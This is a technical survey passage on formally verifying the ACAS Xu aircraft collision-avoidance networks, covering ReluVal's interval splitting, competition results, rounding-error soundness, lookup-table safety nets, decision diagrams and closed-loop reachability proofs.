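ReluVal also uses the derivatives to avoid some cuts. If they show that the output only rises, or only falls, as one input increases across the box, the output's extreme values must lie at the two ends of that input's range, so ReluVal checks those ends and doesn't cut that input. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, this reduced the average running time by about 17%, while choosing the most influential input to cut reduced running time by up to 96% and symbolic intervals reduced it by 99.99%. Nearly all of ReluVal's speed therefore comes from better bounds and well-placed cuts. Plain interval arithmetic with enough pieces would work in principle, but it would be thousands of times slower.

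With good cuts, the computed range approaches the true range from outside, so splitting will eventually prove any property that holds with some margin. If the output reaches the permitted limit somewhere without crossing it, the splitting may never finish.

### ReluVal's results on the ACAS Xu networks

Wang and colleagues ran both programs on the ten properties from 2017. They give the following times, converted here from seconds:

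| Property | Networks | Reluplex | ReluVal | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | over 123 h | 4.1 h | over 30 |
| 2 | 34 | 34.3 h | 32.6 h | 1 |
| 3 | 42 | 9.7 h | 5.3 h | 2 |
| 4 | 42 | 3.9 h | 7.4 min | 32 |
| 5 | 1 | 6.4 h | 3.6 min | 107 |
| 6 | 1 | 61.2 h | 47 s | 4,729 |
| 7 | 1 | over 24 h | 2.6 h | over 9 |
| 8 | 1 | 12.0 h | 40 s | 1,069 |
| 9 | 1 | 32.3 h | 4.3 h | 7 |
| 10 | 1 | 6.6 h | 11 s | 2,165 |

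The abstract reports an average speed-up of 200 times, but the ratios vary too much for an average to be very informative. Reluplex took at least 314 hours on the ten properties combined and ReluVal took 49, a factor of a little over six. Some of that gain probably comes from hardware, since ReluVal spreads its boxes over several processor cores. ReluVal was barely faster on property 2, which accounts for two thirds of its total time.

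ReluVal can also find violations, and it found a counterexample in each of 40 cases where one was known to exist. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which follows the network's gradient from a random starting point, found counterexamples in 24 of those cases from 50 starting points and in 6 from 10 starting points. An attack's failure to find a counterexample is therefore weak evidence that a network is safe.

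The paper adds five properties. Property 13, which has the largest region of the five, requires one network to output "clear of conflict" whenever the intruder is at least 60,000 feet away, at any angle and heading, with both aircraft slower than 360 ft/s. This region fills about 0.09% of one input box, more than four times the share of property 1. Reluplex produced no answer after 48 hours, while ReluVal finished in two and a half minutes. The results table lists only the times, not whether the property held.

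### What the 262,144 pieces covered

One ReluVal run split a single line through the input space into 262,144 pieces and proved 163,915 of them safe. The pieces did not cover the whole input box.

The property, which Wang and colleagues label S₁, applies to the network used when the previous advisory was strong left and τ = 0. It requires the network to advise a strong right turn at distances from 400 to 10,000 feet. The other four inputs are fixed, with the intruder slightly to the left and flying in nearly the opposite direction, and both aircraft moving at 10 ft/s. ReluVal halved the range of distances 18 times, which gave 2¹⁸ = 262,144 pieces, each about a centimetre long. Halving each of the five input ranges 18 times would give 2⁹⁰ pieces, or about 10²⁷.

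The proved pieces cover distances from 400 to 6,402 feet. Beyond that, ReluVal found points where the network gives a different advisory, and the paper calls this range "adversarial". The label is misleading because two aircraft 6,402 feet apart, each flying at 10 ft/s, need more than five minutes to meet, so it is reasonable for the network to stop advising a strong turn at about that distance. The ownship's speed is also below the input box's minimum of 100 ft/s, so the whole line lies outside the box.

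In this run, ReluVal found where the advisory changes, to within about a centimetre, and proved that it does not change anywhere before that. A single verdict that the property fails would not have included either result.

### Property 7 is false

Reluplex timed out on property 7, the claim that one network never advises a strong turn anywhere in the input box. Accounts of ReluVal can give the impression that it proved this property.

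Two statements by Wang and colleagues encourage that reading. Their introduction claims formal guarantees for all 15 properties, and their abstract describes a property that ReluVal verified within 4 hours after Reluplex had failed to do so in more than 5 days. The claim in the introduction cannot mean that all 15 properties hold, because many networks violate property 2, and Reluplex had already found a real violation of property 8. The times in the abstract match property 1, on which Reluplex ran for 123 hours and ReluVal for about four. For property 7, the paper gives a time of 2.6 hours but does not report whether the property holds.

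The verdict on property 7 comes from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), which lists the outcome of every ACAS Xu test in an annual contest between verifiers. The tests are listed by number instead of property, but their order is clear. Properties 1 to 4 are tested on 45 networks each, then properties 5 to 10 on one network each. Counting from zero, test 182 is property 7. The surrounding results fit this order because they match what Reluplex found in 2017, with a counterexample for property 8 and none for properties 5, 6, 9 and 10.

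Number 182 has a counterexample, an input in its box for which the network advises a strong turn although the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for another 100 seconds. One tool found such an input in 6.4 seconds, nearly all of it start-up time. The organisers run the network on each submitted counterexample and check the output, so the result does not depend on trusting the tool.

The only one of the ten original properties that covers a whole box is false. That does not necessarily make the network dangerous, because a needless strong turn is a nuisance in most encounters, and a single counterexample does not show how often such turns would occur.

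### The benchmark in 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP has taken place every year since 2020, and the ACAS Xu set has become one of its standard benchmarks. The set has 186 tests, 15 more than in 2017, because the competition checks properties 2 to 4 on all 45 networks. Each test has a limit of 116 seconds, so that the full set fits into six hours. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues recorded these results:

| Tool | Reported as proved | Counterexamples found | Solved, of 186 |
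|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| nnenum | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 139 | 46 | 185 |
| CORA | 137 | 46 | 183 |
| SobolBox | 118 | 43 | 161 |
| NNV | 71 | 39 | 110 |

Three tools solved every case, including the five on which Reluplex had run out of time. Reluplex needed 50 hours for property 6 in 2017, while nnenum needed less than five seconds on a machine with 64 virtual processors. Unlike the other tools, SobolBox relies on sampling the network and searching for its extreme outputs, so its 118 "proved" results are confident guesses. In one further case, it wrongly reported that a network did not violate property 2.

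Reluplex reported in 2017 that 35 of 36 networks violate property 2, but Wang and colleagues found that rounding errors had produced two of the counterexamples. The two networks affected are the one for a previous advisory of strong left with τ = 1 and the one for strong right with τ = 5. Both satisfy the property in the competition's 2025 results, so the correct count for the original 36 networks is 33 violations and 3 proofs.

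Properties 3 and 4 have violations in the competition because it added the three networks that Katz and colleagues had left out, all of which violate both properties. These networks cover situations where at least a minute remains before the aircraft lose vertical separation. "Clear of conflict" may then be sensible even when an intruder is straight ahead, which is presumably why the 2017 study excluded these networks.

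*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the contest reused the same 186 tests and time limit a year later. No test in the set was left unsolved in 2025, so the set can no longer show which of the best tools is stronger. The 2026 contest added two ACAS Xu sets, "isomorphic" and "monotonic", with 50 tests each. They use a new version of the competition's specification language, which can describe several networks, or several runs of one network, in a single property. The old version could not directly express a comparison between two networks or between one network's outputs at two inputs.

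The original benchmark's 139 proofs cover only the small input regions chosen in 2017. Completing them in seconds does not extend them to other inputs or to properties the benchmark doesn't list.

### Dividing the work differently

Each box can be checked independently, so many processors can share the work. But some boxes need far more splitting than others, and it is hard to tell in advance which ones. Wang and colleagues noticed that most of their processors soon sat idle while a few worked through the hard boxes, so they added a procedure that passes parts of those boxes to idle processors.

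Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, developed this into split-and-conquer, a method for Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. It divides a problem into parts and gives each part a time limit. Any part that exceeds the limit is divided again, and the new parts get more time. The method can divide a problem by cutting an input's range, as ReluVal does, or by fixing a ReLU as active or inactive, as Reluplex does. Cutting input ranges suits ACAS Xu because its networks have only five inputs. For a network with many inputs, fixing ReLUs is often the only practical option.

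A third approach splits the input set according to the network's ReLUs. Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, push the whole set through the network one layer at a time. When the set reaches a ReLU whose incoming sum is positive for some inputs and negative for others, the method cuts the set where the sum is zero and follows both parts separately. For the toy network, this means a single cut at x = 0.

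On each final piece the network is linear, so the computed outputs are exact. The pieces are slanted shapes with flat sides instead of boxes, and there can be very many of them. Bak and his co-authors made exact analysis of the ACAS Xu networks much faster, sometimes by a factor of hundreds. Their tool nnenum, one of the three that solved every test in 2025, first computes an overestimate of the outputs and divides a set exactly only if the overestimate doesn't settle whether the property holds.

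### How much of a region violates a property

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't distinguish a network with one bad input from one that is wrong half the time. For property 2, which 33 of the original 36 networks violate, it is more useful to know what fraction of the region is affected. *Probabilistic verification* measures this fraction, and input splitting is a direct way to do so.

The verifier sorts the pieces into three groups: those where it has proved the property, those where it has proved that every point violates it, and those still undecided. The first group's share of the box's volume is a guaranteed minimum for the safe fraction, and the second group's share is a guaranteed minimum for the violating fraction. Further cutting shrinks the undecided group and tightens both bounds. If some encounters are more likely than others, the verifier can weight each piece by its probability instead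 of its volume.

One counterexample in a piece is not enough to place that piece in the second group. In the run with 262,144 pieces, ReluVal proved about 62.5% of the line safe and found at least one violation in nearly all of the remaining pieces. This shows only that at most about 37.5% of the line violates the property. To show that the violating fraction is close to 37.5%, ReluVal would also have to prove that the network never advises a strong right turn in the remaining pieces.

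Computing the exact fraction of inputs that violate a property is harder than finding a single counterexample. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) showed that counting all violating inputs is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems of counting solutions that can each be checked quickly. They also proposed a faster randomised method whose bounds on the fraction hold with a stated probability.

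A guarantee from sampling is weaker than one from splitting. With a claim such as "at most 1% of the region violates the property, with 99% confidence", up to 1% of inputs may violate the property, and the bound itself may be wrong because the sample was unlucky. With splitting, only the first doubt remains. Both guarantees also depend on how the inputs are weighted.

### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

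All these proofs describe a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but computers round. The verifier may therefore make rounding errors while it searches for a proof, and the network may make them in use.

Katz and colleagues acknowledged the first problem in 2017, and the two false counterexamples to property 2 show that it occurs in practice. Wang and colleagues illustrate how such errors grow. Suppose a unit's output lies between 0.00000001 and 0.00000002, but the computer keeps only seven decimal places, so both bounds become 0. If the next layer multiplies the value by 1,000, the correct range is 0.00001 to 0.00002, but the computed bounds are still 0 and exclude the true values.

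ReluVal avoids this with outward rounding, which always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The computed range may be slightly too wide, but it always contains the exact one. Rounding can therefore make such a verifier fail to prove a true property, but it will not make it accept a false one.

An error in a proof is more troubling than a false counterexample, because anyone can expose a false counterexample by running the network once. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) showed that such proof errors can be exploited in practice. Jia and Rinard took image networks that a complete verifier had declared robust around certain images, and systematically searched for inputs that violated this guarantee. They found such inputs by exploiting small numerical errors that the verifier had ignored.

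Outward rounding does not solve the second problem. The rounded result of a sum depends on the order of the additions, which varies between processors and software libraries. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish a verifier that correctly bounds a network's exact output from one that bounds the output of the deployed program. They built networks that detect features of the machine they run on, such as the order of additions, and change their behavior accordingly. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable to these networks. The networks were designed to deceive, and nothing suggests that the ACAS Xu networks behave this way, but the results show that a proof about exact arithmetic may not hold for the deployed code.

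The competition had the same problem in 2025. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another, so they scored every tool twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, the number of NeuralSAT's answers counted as wrong across the regular benchmarks rose from 5 to 17, and CORA's rose from 2 to 20. The ACAS Xu scores were the same under both rules, which suggests that the results on that benchmark do not depend on such small margins.

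The organisers tightened the rules for 2026. A counterexample's input must now lie exactly within the specified region, and a fixed version of the reference software recomputes the output. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that reports the counterexample still gets its points, but the result cannot count against another tool that claims a proof. Ladner and colleagues accept that this makes the scoring reproducible but does not settle the borderline cases, because the reference software also rounds.

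A claimed proof is still much harder to check than a counterexample. To make checking easier, the verifier can output its reasoning in a form that a small, simple program can check. In the earlier proof that the toy network's output y cannot reach 1.1, the branch where x is at least 0 has y = x, x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 1.1. Together these give 1.1 ≤ 1, which is impossible. The other branch ends in the same contradiction with −x in place of x. The checker only needs to confirm, using exact fractions, that the branches cover every case and that each contradiction follows.

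*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added proof production to Marabou. Each branch of the search ends with a list of multipliers. Multiplying the inequalities by them and adding the results gives a contradiction. In tests on the ACAS Xu networks, the method produced proofs in almost all cases with little extra running time.

The need for such proofs has grown with the number of tools. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT and 58 from nnenum across the regular benchmarks, although both had solved the whole ACAS Xu set correctly a year earlier. Vibecheck, a verifier built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second overall. It had no recorded wrong answers, but with a checkable proof, users would not have to trust its code. The organisers describe mandatory proofs as a long-term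 goal, so a tool can still earn points for claiming that a property holds without supplying a proof.

Even a checked proof describes the network in exact arithmetic, whereas the deployed program rounds. To cover that program, a verifier could prove the property with a margin larger than any rounding error the program can make. For "never clear of conflict", it would have to prove that at every input in the box, some other advisory beats COC by at least that margin. The ten original properties require no such margin.

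## Comparing the networks with the lookup tables across the domain

The ten properties leave most encounters unspecified, but the lookup table lists an advisory for every point of its grid. Anyone who accepts the table as correct can replace the ten properties with a single requirement that the network give the same advisory as the table everywhere in the domain. A verifier can check this one box at a time, using the cells of the grid as boxes.

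### What agreement means between grid points

Suppose a made-up table lists strong left at distances of 4,000 and 5,000 feet and clear of conflict (COC) at 7,000 feet, with all other variables fixed. The table does not determine where between 5,000 and 7,000 feet the advice should change. A reasonable rule allows the network to give the advisory from either of two neighbouring grid points at any distance between them. The network must then advise strong left from 4,000 to 5,000 feet and may advise either strong left or COC between 5,000 and 7,000 feet.

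With more inputs, the intervals become boxes whose corners are neighbouring grid points. A box has 8 corners in three dimensions and 32 in five. The rule becomes:

advisories of the network anywhere in the box ⊆ advisories of the table at the corners.

Passing this test neither implies nor follows from agreeing with the table at every grid point. A network that wrongly advises COC between 4,300 and 4,600 feet matches the table at all three grid points but fails the box test. The box test can also miss an advisory that occupies a single grid point. If the first entry were COC, strong left would appear only at 5,000 feet, and both intervals would allow COC. A network that always advises COC would then pass the box test despite being wrong at 5,000 feet.

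How the system reads the table between grid points also matters. According to Boniol and colleagues, it uses the nearest grid point, so it can only return an advisory from one of the corners, as the box test requires. Christensen and colleagues say that the original implementations interpolate the costs, which can produce an advisory that no corner has. If COC, weak left and strong left cost 0, 1 and 10 at one grid point and 10, 1 and 0 at the next, the costs halfway are 5, 1 and 5. Weak left then has the lowest cost halfway, but not at either grid point, so a network that copied the interpolated table perfectly would fail the box test.

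### Storing the table wherever the proof fails

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, applied the box test and used its failures to build what they call a *safety net*. The procedure has four steps:

1. DeepPoly, a fast verifier that is sound but not complete, examines every box. It either proves agreement or leaves the box undecided.
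2. Two exact solvers, Reluplex and Planet, work on the undecided boxes.
3. The safety net stores every box for which agreement remains unproved, together with the table entries for that box.
4. In flight, a check module tests whether the current state lies in a stored box. If it does, the system uses the table, and otherwise it runs the network.

A failed proof therefore uses some memory but does not block the design. Even a poor network gives a correct system, though if the network is poor enough, the stored boxes take up as much memory as the table.

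DeepPoly took about 15 minutes for each set of networks, while the exact solvers took 48 to 63 hours. DeepPoly succeeded quickly where the advisories' scores were far apart. The hard boxes had nearly equal scores and were mostly where the system orders a turn.

The proofs cover a much smaller domain than the method could in principle handle. Damour and colleagues count 36.8 million five-dimensional boxes in the input space, but they built the safety net only for τ = 0, with the ownship's speed fixed at 438 ft/s and the intruder's at 414 ft/s. Only the distance and the two angles then vary, which leaves 304,000 boxes. Fixing the speeds reduces the count by a factor of 121 (11 × 11), because the 12 grid values for each speed form 11 intervals. If each box took the same time, the exact solvers would need eight to ten months for all 36.8 million, and a box with five free inputs is usually harder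 to verify than one with three.

For those two speeds, the check covers the full continuous range of distances and angles, including values between grid points. It does not cover an encounter in which the ownship flies at 439 ft/s. Damour and colleagues argue that the chosen speeds are the worst case most of the time because slower aircraft lead to similar decisions. They do not prove this, and even a proof would not cover faster aircraft. The chosen speeds are about 260 and 245 knots, while the standard's envelope extends to 600 knots.

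The agreement requirement is also looser in some boxes than in others. In 87% of them, the table gives the same advisory at every corner, so the network must give that advisory throughout the box. The other 13% allow two or more advisories. If the table gives strong left at one corner and strong right at another, a network may give either anywhere in the box and still pass.

The safety net's size depended heavily on the networks. The stored boxes took up 974 kB for the 2017 research networks, and 4.1 and 4.0 kB for two newly trained sets. Each box needs 24 bytes for its lower and upper corners, so this is about 40,600 boxes, or 13% of the total, for the research networks and about 170 for each new set. Christensen and colleagues give larger figures for the new sets, 162 and 39 kB, which would mean about 6,750 and 1,600 boxes. With either set of figures, the solvers proved agreement on at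 least 97% of the boxes for the new networks.

### Testing every grid point of HCAS and VCAS

Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for HCAS and VCAS, the simplified open-source systems. They replaced the proofs over boxes with a test of each network at every point on its grid, and stored the points where it gave the wrong advisory. This needs no verifier, because it only evaluates the network a finite number of times.

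They trained new networks for the purpose, and tested them on the training data because each network only has to memorise a finite list. This would be a serious mistake in most machine learning, where a model has to handle unseen examples. They also replaced the original scores with a training target of 1 for the best advisory and 0 for all others. For small VCAS networks, this reduced the typical share of wrong points at least tenfold, but a network trained this way no longer estimates the scores of the other advisories.

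| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points tested | 2,151,680 | 36,481,185 |
| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Points stored | about 7,500 | about 813,500 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored points | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The combined system gives the table's advisory at every grid point. It rounds each live input to the closest grid point before consulting the stored points or the network, so the network only receives inputs that have been tested. The network's errors between grid points, like the false COC between 4,300 and 4,600 feet in the example above, therefore cannot affect the advice.

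Rounding introduces errors in the intruder's position. The HCAS grid has angles 9 degrees apart, so the system can misplace an intruder by up to 4.5 degrees, which is about 1,570 feet to the side at a distance of 20,000 feet. At the far end of the grid, the distances are 8,000 feet apart. The guarantee is that the system matches the table when inputs are rounded in this way. The test does not show whether the table's grid is fine enough for safe advice. Damour and colleagues avoid rounding by giving their networks the measured values directly, but they had to use slow solvers to justify this.

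Christensen and colleagues compare the safety nets with the 4 GiB that an ACAS Xu table needs, which overstates the memory savings. By this measure the HCAS safety net is about 860 times smaller, but HCAS has far fewer states than ACAS Xu, and its safety net returns only advisories, without scores. A plain list with one byte for each grid point would take 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 34.8 MiB for VCAS, less than the safety nets take. Most of the excess comes from the search structure, which uses 200 to 300 bytes for each stored point. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a compact format would shrink the VCAS safety net to about 20 MiB.

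Neither result carries over to the full system. The standard's whole envelope has 1.2 billion grid points for each combination of timing and previous advisory, and Christensen and colleagues expect a safety net for it to be considerably larger. If the networks were still wrong at 0.35% of the points, each combination would add 4.2 million stored points, or 88 MB at 21 bytes each. The 40 combinations would need 3.5 GB, about as much as the original table. Testing would still be practical, because 48 billion evaluations would take about 11 days at the 20 microseconds that one HCAS evaluation takes on a desktop processor.

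### An exact copy of the tables

Boniol and colleagues avoid any approximation by turning the five ACAS Xu tables into *binary decision diagrams*, which determine an output by testing the input one bit at a time.

Their introductory example has three yes-or-no inputs, x, y and z, and the output is yes if y is true and at least one of x and z is true. A full decision tree has eight end points, one for each combination of inputs. A decision diagram can merge branches that continue in the same way, so it needs only three tests if y comes first. If y is false, the output is no. If y is true, the next test is x, and z is tested only if x is false. The order of the tests affects the size of the diagram. Testing y between x and z would take four tests, because y would have to be tested separately for each value of x.

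An ACAS Xu state takes 30 bits: six each for the distance and the two angles, and four each for the two speeds and τ. The codes for neighbouring grid values differ in only one bit, which helps the program merge neighbouring states that have the same advisory. Boniol and colleagues build one diagram for each advisory and check that every state belongs to exactly one of them. For the table whose previous advisory is strong right, reordering the bits reduced the diagrams from 902,180 tests to 483,638.

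The finished diagrams take up between 1.8 and 2.8 MB each, compared with 944 MB for one table, partly because they leave out the costs. The researchers estimate that a fair comparison would count about 94 MB per table, which still makes the diagrams about 34 to 52 times smaller. Each diagram is larger than the nine networks that replace one table, which together take up about 0.5 MB, but it reproduces the table's advisory at all 90 million states.

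The best order places the bits for τ at or near the end, which suggests that τ influences the advisory less than the other variables do. Boniol and colleagues conclude that splitting the networks by τ, as the Stanford researchers did, may not have been the best choice.

Verification also becomes simple. The program builds a diagram for the states in a property's region, combines it with the diagrams of the advisories, and keeps only the states where the advisory violates the property. If none remain, the property holds at every grid point in the region. Otherwise, the remaining states are a complete list of counterexamples, whereas a network verifier usually stops after finding one.

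Properties can also relate two inputs to each other. Boniol and colleagues add an eleventh property, which requires COC when the intruder is directly behind, at least 8,500 feet away, on nearly the same heading and no faster than the ownship. Such an intruder cannot catch up. A simple input box cannot express "no faster than the ownship", because the limit on one speed depends on the other. The property holds in all five tables.

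Because the diagrams do not store costs, they cannot be used to choose one advisory when there are several intruders. Boniol and colleagues estimate that storing the lowest cost would take about 15 additional bits and make the diagrams much larger. The diagrams therefore cannot fully replace the tables, but they are a complete reference for checking which advisory a network should give for a single intruder.

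### How often the research networks agree

Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 research networks with the tables, using the first network for each previous advisory. They separated the states where the table's advisory is COC from those where it is a turn.

| Network | Agreement where the table says COC | Agreement where the table orders a turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.76% | 57.44% |
| 2 | 96.58% | 69.95% |
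| 3 | 92.30% | 68.53% |
| 4 | 98.54% | 59.58% |
| 5 | 98.22% | 59.87% |

A single average would hide this difference. Damour and colleagues found that COC makes up 95% of the table's advisories at distances above 10,000 feet, but only 15% below 5,000 feet. On a set of states with 95% COC, network 1 would agree with the table about 95.7% of the time, compared with 95% for a network that always output COC. The figures of 99.65% for HCAS and 97.77% for VCAS are also averages over all states, but in those systems the safety net corrects the remaining errors, so the error rates only determine how much the safety net has to store.

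The research networks have no such correction, and they disagree with the table in 30% to 43% of the states where it orders a turn. This seems inconsistent with the simulations by Julian and colleagues, in which the networks produced slightly fewer near mid-air collisions than the table. Part of the explanation may be that not every disagreement matters. Choosing weak left instead of strong left counts as an error, just as choosing COC or a turn in the wrong direction does. Damour and colleagues also note that at very short range the advisories have similar costs, so the network's choice may be almost as good as the table's. Simulated encounters also reach some grid states more often than others.

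Some of the disagreement may arise because the networks were trained on a smaller version of the table. Each network also covers only one value of τ, so a fair comparison must leave out states with other values. The agreement rates show that the networks are poor copies of these tables where a turn is due. Judging how dangerous that is would require knowing which advisories the networks give instead and how much worse they score in the tables.

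### When the table itself fails a property

Boniol and colleagues also checked the ten properties from 2017 on the lookup tables, and several failed. They note that the original study tested many properties on only some of the networks, without a clear explanation. They applied every property except property 8 to all five previous advisories. A property written for one situation may not make sense in another, so failures outside the original scope need separate treatment.

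The table below sorts the verdicts by the previous advisories for which Katz and colleagues had originally tested each property.

| Property | Original previous advisories | Tables, original scope | Tables, added scope | Research networks, original scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all five | fails for COC, strong left, strong right | none | 41 proved in 2017, no violation |
| 2 | the four turns | fails for strong left, strong right | fails for COC | 33 of 36 violate it |
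| 3 and 4 | all five | hold | none | hold |
| 5 | COC | holds | fails for weak right, strong right | holds |
| 6 | COC | holds | holds | holds |
| 7 | COC | holds | fails for weak left, weak right | violated |
| 8 | weak left | holds | not tested | violated |
| 9 | weak right | holds | holds | holds |
| 10 | strong left | holds | holds | holds |

The failures of properties 5 and 7 appear only in the added scope, so they do not contradict the claims of the 2017 study. Property 7 forbids strong turns while 100 seconds remain before the aircraft lose vertical separation. That requirement is plausible when the system has not yet detected a conflict. If the aircraft is already in a weak turn, the system has detected one, and strengthening the turn may be sensible. Property 5 likewise requires a strong right turn from an aircraft that had no previous advisory.

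Only properties 1 and 2 fail in the tables within their original scope, and most of the networks also violate property 2. Property 1 is therefore the only one that the 2017 proofs established for networks and that the tables appear to violate. Boniol and colleagues write that several properties verified on the networks do not hold in the tables, but within the original scope the evidence supports this only for property 1.

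Even that case is uncertain, because the diagrams store no scores. Property 1 says that the COC score is at most 1,500, and property 2 says that COC does not have the worst score, so neither can be checked on the diagrams as written. Boniol and colleagues do not explain what they tested instead. A natural substitute would be "the table advises COC". Both properties apply to the same region, a distant and much slower intruder, so this substitute would make them the same property, with the same verdicts. The published verdicts for the two properties are indeed identical on each of the five tables.

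If that is what happened, the failures are weaker evidence than they seem. If the table advises COC, then COC cannot be the worst advisory, so property 2 holds. But property 2 can also hold when the table advises something else, because COC can lose narrowly to a weak turn without being the worst of the five. Losing to another advisory also does not mean that the COC score exceeds 1,500. Boniol and colleagues report that every counterexample is also a violation in the original tables, which contain the costs, but this settles the matter only if they checked the costs and not just the advisory. One could find out by looking up the five costs at each counterexample.

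Property 2, as originally stated, may fail in the tables. Damour and colleagues describe a region where the table adds 4,000 to the cost of COC if the previous advisory was a turn. Where the other advisories have low costs, this would give COC the highest cost of the five, so the networks that violate property 2 may be copying the table correctly.

The verdict "holds" is also limited to grid points, so a region containing none would pass automatically. If the table's 39 values for each angle are evenly spaced around the circle, they lie about 9.5 degrees apart. The region of property 8 extends less than 6 degrees to either side of an equal heading, so it would contain only one grid value for the intruder's heading.

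### The table or the property as the standard

Property 8 gives the clearest evidence of an error in the network, because the table satisfies the property and the network violates it. Property 7 looks similar, since the network advises a strong turn somewhere in the property's box and the table does so at none of its grid points there, but the counterexample might lie between grid points. For property 2, the table and most of the networks may both violate the property, so a wrong guess about the intended behaviour is the likelier explanation. Property 1 would be the unusual case in which the networks satisfy a requirement that the table they approximate does not.

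Damour and colleagues treat the table as the requirement. They argue that it is part of the published standard, whereas the ten properties have no explicit link to that standard and would not be enough to certify a system. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) develops structured arguments for certification and applies them to ACAS Xu. The central step, as Christensen and colleagues summarise it, is that if the table is the formal specification, exact agreement with it amounts to an exhaustive check of the requirements.

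Comparing the network with the table works well for compression, which aims to reproduce an approved system in less memory. Any error in the table would already be in the approved system, and the network would not add to it. The comparison also spares people from having to decide after the fact whether a violation is acceptable, the problem that made the 2017 results hard to interpret.

The table is still the product of a model whose designers chose the grid and the penalties for collisions and needless alerts. *Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy* (Perotto, 2024) lists drawbacks of the current specification, including the need to match continuous observations to discrete states and the assumption of a single intruder. Perotto proposes learning a better policy from the underlying problem, with more observations, more actions and several aircraft, rather than compressing the table.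 Agreement with the table would be the wrong test for such a policy, since any improvement would count as an error.

Boniol and colleagues leave open whether the ground truth is the table or higher-level operational requirements. For a compressed copy, the table is the better ground truth, because the copy is meant to reproduce it. If a property fails on the table, someone who understands the encounter has to decide whether the table's advice is wrong or the property is too strict. For property 1, this requires the actual costs, and for property 7 it requires knowing whether the strong turn helps an aircraft that is already turning.

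Because a network is hard to inspect, Damour and colleagues used simulations, as well as checking agreement, to compare how aircraft behave under the network-based system and under the real table. A box test checks one advisory at a time, but an aircraft follows a new advisory every second, so a difference that is harmless in one second can lead to a different encounter in the next.

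## Checking that the aircraft stay apart over a whole encounter

A collision-avoidance system gives a new advisory every second, and whether two aircraft stay apart depends on the whole series of advisories. For example, Property 3 of 2017 requires only that a network not advise "clear of conflict" (COC) when an intruder is close ahead and approaching. A network that alternated between strong left and strong right every second would satisfy this property, but an aircraft following its advisories would still fly almost straight into the intruder.

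The networks can also make an encounter worse. In one case that Bak and Tran found, an intruder flying at 1,100 ft/s approaches from behind the ownship, which is flying at 114 ft/s at the same altitude. If neither turned, they would pass about 4,300 feet apart, by the closest-approach formula. But when the intruder is 54,500 feet away, the network advises a weak right turn, and it keeps advising right turns for 54 seconds, until the aircraft are 253 feet apart.

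*Closed-loop verification* combines the network with a model of how the aircraft move. It aims to prove that no series of advisories leads to a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically.

### From one cell to the next

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, did this for HCAS and VCAS, the simplified horizontal and vertical systems. Their method has five steps:

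1. Cut the space of encounter states into small cells, and mark the cells in which an encounter can begin.
2. For every cell, use ReluVal to find which advisories the network can give anywhere inside it.
3. For each of those advisories, calculate where the aircraft could be one second later, given limits on how the pilot and the intruder fly.
4. Mark every cell that overlaps this region as reachable, and repeat from the reachable cells.
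5. Stop without a proof if a reachable cell contains a near mid-air collision. If the set of reachable cells stops changing and contains none, the aircraft stay apart for all future time.

A cell from VCAS shows the arithmetic. Let h be the intruder's altitude minus the ownship's, v the ownship's climb rate and a its acceleration. If the intruder flies level, then one second later

h′ = h − v − a/2 and v′ = v + a.

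Suppose the network can advise either a descent or COC in a cell with h from 100 to 110 feet and v from 0 to 2 ft/s. In the model, a pilot told to descend accelerates downwards at 12.2 ft/s², while a pilot given COC has no advisory to follow and may accelerate upwards or downwards at up to 3 ft/s².

| Advisory | Acceleration a (ft/s²) | New altitude difference h′ (ft) | New climb rate v′ (ft/s) |
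|---|---|---|---|
| Descend | −12.2 | 104.1 to 116.1 | −12.2 to −10.2 |
| COC | −3 to 3 | 96.5 to 111.5 | −3 to 5 |

If the aircraft lose horizontal separation at that moment, the COC row contains a near mid-air collision, because h′ can fall below 100 feet. If more time is left, the method marks the overlapping cells and looks up their advisories.

The ranges in the COC row include combinations that cannot occur. For example, an altitude difference of 96.5 feet requires the ownship to accelerate upwards, so it cannot be descending at 3 ft/s at the end of that second. Julian and Kochenderfer exclude many such cases by using the fact that 2h′ + v′ always equals 2h − v, which lies between 198 and 220 in this cell. In the example, 2h′ + v′ is 190, so the combination is excluded.

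The method still overestimates what can happen. It assumes that any advisory the network might give somewhere in a cell is possible at every point in that cell, and it marks a whole cell as reachable even if only a corner of it is. A proof therefore holds for the real networks under the model's assumptions, but a failed proof does not show that a collision can happen.

### What the proofs for VCAS and HCAS assume

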